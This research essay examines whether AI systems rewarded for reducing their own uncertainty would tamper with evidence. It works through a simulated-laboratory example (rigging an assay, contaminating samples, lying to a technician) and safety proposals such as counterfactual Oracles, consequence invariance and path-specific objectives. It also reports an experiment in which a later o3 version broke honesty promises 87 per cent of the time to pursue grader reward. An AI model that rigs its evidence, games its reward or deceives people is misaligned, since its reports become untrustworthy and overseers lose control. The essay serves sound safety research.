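There is some evidence that models can come to pursue reward itself. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied an earlier and a later version of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. They used invented documents to teach some copies of each version that the automatic grader valued finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders valued honesty, and taught other copies the reverse. The later version broke an explicit promise to be honest 87 per cent of the time when taught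 that the grader valued finishing the task, and 9 per cent when taught that it valued honesty. For the earlier version, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent. The finding applies only to the kinds of task they tested, and o3's training did not use a belief objective, but the result makes it harder to assume that a reward will remain only a training signal.

### The missing experiment

A direct test would give an agent a pure information-gain objective and an evidence source it could corrupt. None of the experiments so far has had both. The agents that Rhinehart and colleagues trained could freeze or shoot the things they were watching, but could not alter the observations themselves. Zhao's model could tamper only with its own text, and Hu's search agent could choose what to look up but could not edit the documents.

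A simulated laboratory would be enough to test what happens when an agent is rewarded for its own beliefs. The agent would have to find out which of two theories was true, using three readings from a good assay. It could also edit a settings file to make every reading positive. Researchers would reward it only for the fall in the entropy of its beliefs, and would keep the true answer to themselves so that they could measure its accuracy afterwards.

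In one version, the updating rule would ignore the settings file. Rigging the assay would then earn more reward than unrigged readings, so an agent that learned to maximise its reward should rig it. In a second version, the rule would take the file into account, and rigging would earn no reward. A third version would keep the first version's faulty rule but use the log score of the resulting probabilities as the reward. Rigging would then earn about −4.76 on average, compared with −0.138 for unrigged readings, so the agent should leave the file alone.

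If the agent in the first version did rig the assay, researchers would still need to learn whether it had acquired a goal or a habit. They could replace the settings file with a simulated technician who would report any reading the agent asked for. An agent that had merely learned to edit a file would probably ignore her, whereas one that had learned to pursue certainty might ask her for three positives. Researchers could also use Højmark and colleagues' method to teach copies of the agent opposite beliefs about whether the updating rule can detect false readings. If only the copies that believed the rule could not detect false readings asked the technician to lie, that would be good evidence that the agent was pursuing the fall in entropy.

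## Whether the incentive to act on the world can be designed away

A designer may prefer to build a capable system so that it has no reason to ask the technician to lie, rather than wait to see whether it does. Bengio and colleagues warn in their 2025 proposal that an AI designing experiments might tamper with its sources of information gain, and they briefly suggest two precautions. Designers can exclude tampering from the scope of the experiment, and they can have the AI treat its own computations as outside the world it reasons about.

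### Leaving tampering out of scope

Treating the computations as external stops a system from planning to overwrite its own probabilities. If the imagined world it plans in does not contain its computer, no plan can include editing that computer or protecting it from an engineer who wants to switch it off.

The drawback is that the system overlooks the real effects of its own hardware. If heat from its computer is spoiling the reagent, it can't work out why the assay has become unreliable.

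The assay machine has to stay inside the imagined world because the experiment is about what the machine will read, so the designer has to prevent rigging by limiting what the system may propose. If the designer forbids proposals that alter the machine, the system could still propose rinsing the sample cup before each run with a solution that contains the chemical the assay detects, which would make every reading positive. If the updating rule ignores contamination, three of these readings remove 0.985 bits of uncertainty, compared with the 0.862 bits expected from three uncontaminated readings. The designer could then forbid anything that affects the reading, but that would also rule out choosing which sample to test and running the assay at all.

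Every other remedy faces the same difficulty. An experiment provides information only because an action changes what the system later observes. If a designer cuts the whole causal chain from the system's choice to the reading, the system has no reason to tamper or to prefer the good assay to the poor one. Cutting only part of the chain requires someone to decide which part.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

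Predictions can affect the world even without an experiment. A forecast that a bank will fail can start the run that ruins it, and a forecast that the bank is sound can keep depositors calm. Researchers call this performative prediction. If either forecast would come true once published, accuracy gives no reason to choose one over the other. Bengio and colleagues note in the 2025 proposal that even a purely predictive AI could choose between self-fulfilling prophecies.

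Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed a way to remove the influence of the forecast. An Oracle is an AI that can only answer questions. In their design, the Oracle usually shuts down with a reward of zero before anyone reads its answer. Occasionally, an "erasure event" hides the answer from everyone, and an automated system waits for the outcome and scores the answer against it. The reward is:

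R = I × S(F, o)

Here I is 1 if an erasure happens and 0 otherwise, F is the quantity being estimated, o is the Oracle's answer, and S is a scoring rule that rewards honest estimates, such as −(F − o)². The Oracle can earn a reward only when nobody sees its answer, so it does best to report the value it expects F to have in that case.

Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network this way to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody saw the forecast, the profits ranged from 0 to 25. Publishing a forecast changed a company's profit to 70 per cent of what it would have been plus 60 per cent of the forecast. For a company that would have made 6, the trained Oracle forecasts 6, and publication raises the profit to 7.8. A forecast of 10.5 would come true, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. The network's error fell to zero only when its answers were hidden.

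Critics of Scientist AI object to this loss of accuracy because people consult forecasts to act on them, so a forecast for a world where nobody reads it describes the wrong world. However, a warning often should describe that world. A city that asks about flooding wants to know what will happen if it does nothing, so it can prevent the flood. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) makes this point about questions on future risks. It also describes a variant in which erasures happen only in the imagined world where the system plans. Users can then read every answer, but the answers depend on how well the system models a world in which nobody reads them.

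A counterfactual Oracle can answer "What will the good assay read?" because the laboratory can hide the answer and still run the assay. Armstrong and O'Rourke require such a test. For example, an answer about whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if somebody tries the treatment after the answer is hidden.

The design fails for "Which assay should we run?" If nobody reads the answer, nobody runs the recommended assay, so recommending the good assay or the poor one yields 0 bits either way. The laboratory could have a robot carry out hidden recommendations, but then the recommendations would affect the world through the robot. The design also assumes that the Oracle cannot manipulate the automated scoring, but an information seeker would be scored using the assay it might rig.

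A predictor can get around this by estimating how likely each assay would be to give a positive reading if someone ran it, first supposing A is true and then supposing B is. Its estimates are 0.9 and 0.1 for the good assay, and 0.6 and 0.4 for the poor one. These are enough to calculate that the good assay is worth 0.531 bits and the poor one 0.029. The predictor has only described what would happen, so something else has to choose which assay to run.

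### Training without regard to consequences

LawZero's recent work relies on this division between predicting and choosing. Fornasiere and colleagues propose that trainers ask the predictor how likely an event would be if the predictor gave a particular answer, and repeat the question for many answers. They acknowledge that getting accurate replies remains an open problem. In the 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues warn that the hypothetical premise may contradict the training data. A conditional probability is the probability of the premise and the event together, divided by the probability of the premise. If the premise is impossible, this ratio is 0/0, and any reply satisfies the training objective.

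In the 2026 safety paper, Bengio and colleagues require what they call consequence invariance. Training uses a fixed dataset and a fixed prior, and its objective reaches zero only when the predictor matches the exact Bayesian posterior. No part of the process may reward, penalise, rank or select a predictor because of the effects of its published answers, whether those effects are real, predicted or desired. The predictor may still learn to forecast effects, so training can penalise it for misjudging how a technician would respond to a threat, but cannot reward it because a threat worked.

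The requirement restricts developers as well as algorithms. Suppose a laboratory tries ten versions of a system for a month and keeps the one whose uncertainty fell fastest. A version that happened to jam its assay would have an advantage, even though nobody had written a reward for tampering. Choosing between versions by their errors after deployment would create the same kind of pressure, and the safety paper rules it out.

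Critics have also suggested that a predictor might influence the world in ways that affect its successors' training data. Bengio and colleagues reply that each training run uses data that already exist. Later observations can enter only a later run, as ordinary records, so the current run cannot reward a predictor for causing them.

A short proof shows that the exact posterior meets the requirement. Take any reshuffling σ of possible futures that leaves the past and the prior probabilities unchanged, such as swapping heads and tails for a fair coin that someone will toss tomorrow. The data D concern the past, so σ leaves them alone. For any statements x and y:

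P(σy | σx, D) = P(σy, σx, D) / P(σx, D) = P(y, x, D) / P(x, D) = P(y | x, D)

The middle step holds because σ preserves the prior probabilities. The posterior must therefore give heads and tails the same probability, however much anyone would gain from heads.

No real network computes the exact posterior, and training might pass through a dangerous predictor while approaching it. Bengio and colleagues bound the probability of this by multiplying two numbers. One is the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialised ones with similar training losses. The other is the largest factor by which training could increase that share. They argue that both should be small, because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. For example, a predictor screening the output of a mental-health chatbot might have to misjudge 100 replies to each of 100 users. If one predictor in a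 hundred made each error, and the errors were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

The paper offers that figure only as an illustration, and its theorem does not assume independence. Independence would be a poor assumption for tampering, because one gap in a predictor's knowledge can cause thousands of errors. A predictor that does not know that the rinsing solution contaminates samples will misjudge every experiment that uses it. Bengio and colleagues exclude harm caused by honest, uncoordinated mistakes that result from a lack of data or computing power. A predictor could therefore be as disinterested as they intend and still approve a rigged experiment.

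### Who chooses the experiment

LawZero assigns every choice that depends on consequences to what it calls the Scaffold, ordinary code that surrounds the predictor and follows criteria that engineers can audit. One part of the Scaffold, a guardrail, withholds an output if the predictor estimates that releasing it would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by at least a set amount.

Suppose harm is defined as damage to the assay. The predictor estimates a 1 per cent chance of damage if the Scaffold withholds a proposed experiment and a 3 per cent chance if it releases the proposal. The log-odds, ln[p/(1 − p)], rise by 1.12, from −4.60 to −3.48, so a threshold of 1 would block the proposal. The contaminated rinse does not damage the machine, so it would pass unless the designers had defined harm more broadly. Bengio and colleagues call the choice of definition a very difficult question and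 do not try to resolve it. They also acknowledge that many individually acceptable releases could add up to an unacceptable risk.

The safety argument covers only the predictor. A program that uses it to choose experiments would be part of the Scaffold, and the paper explicitly leaves the safety of agents built on the predictor for later work. Suppose an engineer writes a few lines of code that get the four assay probabilities from the predictor, calculate each assay's expected information gain and choose the assay with the larger gain. The predictor is as neutral as before, but the whole system now pursues a belief objective. It has the same reasons as any other information seeker to recalibrate the assay, keep the refrigerator running and question the technician.

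Writing the objective in code that people can read is an improvement on leaving it hidden in a network's weights. However, an auditor who reads "choose the experiment with the largest expected gain" learns only what the program maximises. The auditor cannot tell from that line which experiments the program will choose, or whether they will be fair tests or rigged ones.

LawZero says explicitly that Scientist AI itself should not seek experiments. In March 2026, Fornasiere and colleagues wrote that the system neither performs experiments nor desires understanding beyond what it can deduce from past data, and that users have no way to give it a drive to resolve uncertainty. In a November 2025 talk, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) compared the system to a theoretical scientist who plans no experiments, but added, "We can use that later for planning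 experiments."

In the same talk, Bengio said that training must exclude both real and anticipated interaction with the world. Expected information gain is a calculation about anticipated interaction, so rewarding the predictor for the information its answers would lead people to collect would break this rule. LawZero has therefore removed experiment seeking from the predictor, but has not shown how to make experiment seeking safe in a system that uses the predictor.

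A predictor that runs no experiments has to wait for data. If the laboratory's two theories are at even odds and no new data arrive, the predictor will stay at 1 bit of uncertainty. Critics argue that good science requires actively looking for evidence, partly because observation alone often cannot distinguish cause from effect. They expect developers who let their systems explore to overtake LawZero.

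Bengio and colleagues reply that the whole system can still search, consult databases and run code, with the Scaffold or people controlling when it does so. The predictor can also learn from experiments that scientists have already done. This is a good answer to the charge that a system without goals would be useless. But it leaves acting to a part of the system that the safety argument does not cover, so the critics' worry about agency still applies to that part.

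### One step at a time, with people running the tests

In the 2025 proposal, people run the generator's experiments, so they can refuse a suspicious one, but this could also give the system a reason to persuade them. A system rewarded for the fall in uncertainty after real experiments would get nothing for a rejected proposal, so it would benefit from making its proposals sound attractive. The generator avoids this because its training examples assume that somebody has performed the experiment, so describing the same experiment more persuasively doesn't increase its reward.

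Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest another restricted design, the low-bandwidth Oracle, which chooses from a short list of answers that people consider safe. Its reward depends only on its current answer, because a series of answers might be dangerous in combination even if each is safe by itself. Suppose the laboratory's list includes "run the good assay" and "rinse the cup", and the rinse contaminates the next sample. Rinsing alone yields no reading, so a system that looks one step ahead has no reason to choose it, but one that planned several steps ahead might rinse the cup to get more consistent readings later.

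As with repairing the good assay, the protection fails if "rinse the cup and run the assay" is a single item on the list. Suppose the system can predict that the rinse guarantees a positive reading, but its updating rule ignores this. At even odds, the rinse gives no advantage on a single reading. After one positive reading, an honest run would remove 0.211 bits of uncertainty on average, while a contaminated run would always remove 0.374. A system that looks only one step ahead would therefore start contaminating samples as soon as it considered A more likely than not. A technician might catch this, but only if she knew what was in the solution.

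### Ignoring one path to the reward

A designer can also leave the system free to act but stop it from earning credit for certain effects. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) apply this idea to states they call delicate, meaning that a reward for the state would be hard to write and an agent could easily do harm by manipulating it. Their examples include a person's political beliefs. They train the agent on the effect its actions have on the reward through every path except those through the delicate state. To calculate this effect, they replace the state's actual value with the value it would have had under some default action.

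In one example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. It gets a reward of 1 for taking a long path and 10 for taking a short one, but a person is blocking the short path, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and earns 10. An agent with a path-specific objective scores the short path as though the person were still standing there, so it takes the long one. If the person falls into the river for some other reason, this agent takes the short path.

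The laboratory can apply the same method to its assay. Suppose the machine starts out poor, and the system will take three readings from it. The updating rule accounts for recalibration but ignores rigging, and the default is to leave the machine alone and run no test. The table shows each plan's value when the designer holds different things at their defaults.

| Plan | Nothing held fixed | Readings held fixed | Whole condition of the assay held fixed | Only rigging held fixed |
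|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run the poor assay as it is | 0.084 bits | 0 bits | 0.084 bits | 0.084 bits |
| Recalibrate it, then run it | 0.862 bits | 0 bits | 0.084 bits | 0.862 bits |
| Recalibrate it, rig it to read positive, then run it | 0.985 bits | 0 bits | 0.084 bits | 0.862 bits |

If the designer holds nothing fixed, the system does best by rigging the assay. Holding the readings fixed makes every plan worthless, because under the default there are no readings. Holding the whole condition of the assay fixed removes the reason to rig it, but also to recalibrate it. To get the intended result, the designer must treat accuracy and rigging as separate variables, which requires knowing that an assay can be stuck as well as inaccurate. Even then, recalibrating the assay and using the contaminated rinse would still score 0.985 bits, because the rinse acts on the sample rather than the machine.

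Marking a variable is easier than listing forbidden acts, because a designer who marks whether the assay is stuck doesn't need to foresee every way of jamming it. However, Farquhar and colleagues point out that experiments alone generally cannot identify path-specific effects over more than one time step, so designers need a simulation or additional assumptions. A designer who could simulate how a stuck assay behaves could often put that knowledge into the updating rule instead, and rigging the assay would then bring no reward.

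The method is more useful when the system gets better evidence by bad means, such as falsely promising the technician confidentiality. A perfect updating rule does nothing to discourage this. The designer could mark the technician's belief about who will hear her answer as delicate, and score the answer as though the system had not influenced that belief. A false promise would then add nothing to the score, but neither would an honest one, so the system would also lose a legitimate reason to reassure her.

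Removing an incentive does not prevent accidental harm. Farquhar and colleagues tested path-specific training on simulated recommendation systems whose users became more interested in whatever topics they saw. The training slowed the change in users' preferences with little loss of accuracy, but even random recommendations caused some change. The method is safe only if unintended effects on the delicate state are unlikely to do harm, and Farquhar and colleagues call proving this an open challenge.

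In the laboratory, when only rigging is held fixed, the system scores 0.862 bits whether or not it rigs the assay, so it has no reason to avoid jamming the assay by accident. If the designer uses the assay's present condition as the default, the system also has no reason to repair an existing jam.

### Making the answer independent of the system's actions

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn what their reward should be while acting to increase it. It calls a learning process unriggable if no course of action changes its expected result, and uninfluenceable if the result depends only on facts about the environment that the agent cannot alter.

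A process can be unriggable and still open to manipulation. In one of their examples, an agent is about to play chess, and a coin toss decides whether it plays white and is rewarded if white wins, or plays black and is rewarded if black wins. Before the toss, the agent can reverse the reward without changing which side it will play. Each reward still has a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable. But reversing the reward means the agent is rewarded for losing, which is much easier than winning, so the agent reverses it.

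Something similar can happen in the laboratory, because the unriggable condition places only the constraint on a learned reward that conservation of expected evidence places on beliefs. Suppose the system tosses a coin to choose whether the rigged assay will read positive or negative, and the updating rule ignores the rigging. After three readings, the probability of A is equally likely to be 0.9986 or 0.0014, so the average is still 0.5. An engineer who checked only for a predictable drift towards one theory would find nothing wrong, even though the entropy of the system's beliefs has fallen by 0.985 bits without it learning anything.

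The uninfluenceable condition rules this out. Applied to the two theories, it requires the system to calculate the probability of A by averaging over possible environments:

P(A | h) = Σ P(A | μ) P(μ | h)

Here μ is a possible environment, and h is the full history of what the system has done and observed. Because the history includes the rigging, a forced reading leaves the probability of A at 0.5. Recalibrating the poor assay and taking three unrigged readings is still worth 0.862 bits. Unlike the other remedies, this one distinguishes useful changes to the assay from tampering without a list of forbidden acts or protected variables.

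It does so only if the possible environments include the true effects of the system's actions. If the contaminated rinse is harmless in all of them, the system has no incentive to use it, because it expects 0.862 bits either way. But it might use the rinse by accident and believe the results.

The condition also does not protect the technician, because a false promise really does improve the evidence. A designer would therefore probably need to combine an accurate model of the instruments with path-specific limits on what the system may do to people. Better science can improve the model, but the limits depend on moral judgement.

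Armstrong and colleagues also offer a counterfactual method for making any learning process uninfluenceable. Farquhar and colleagues describe it as making the result depend on what would have happened if the agent had taken no action. In the laboratory, the system would have to work out what the technician would have said if it had left her alone, instead of which theory is true. A false promise that changed her answer would make that answer worse evidence of what she would have said, so the system would have a reason not to lie to her. But the answer she would have given if left alone is her guarded one, which points to the true theory only six times in ten.
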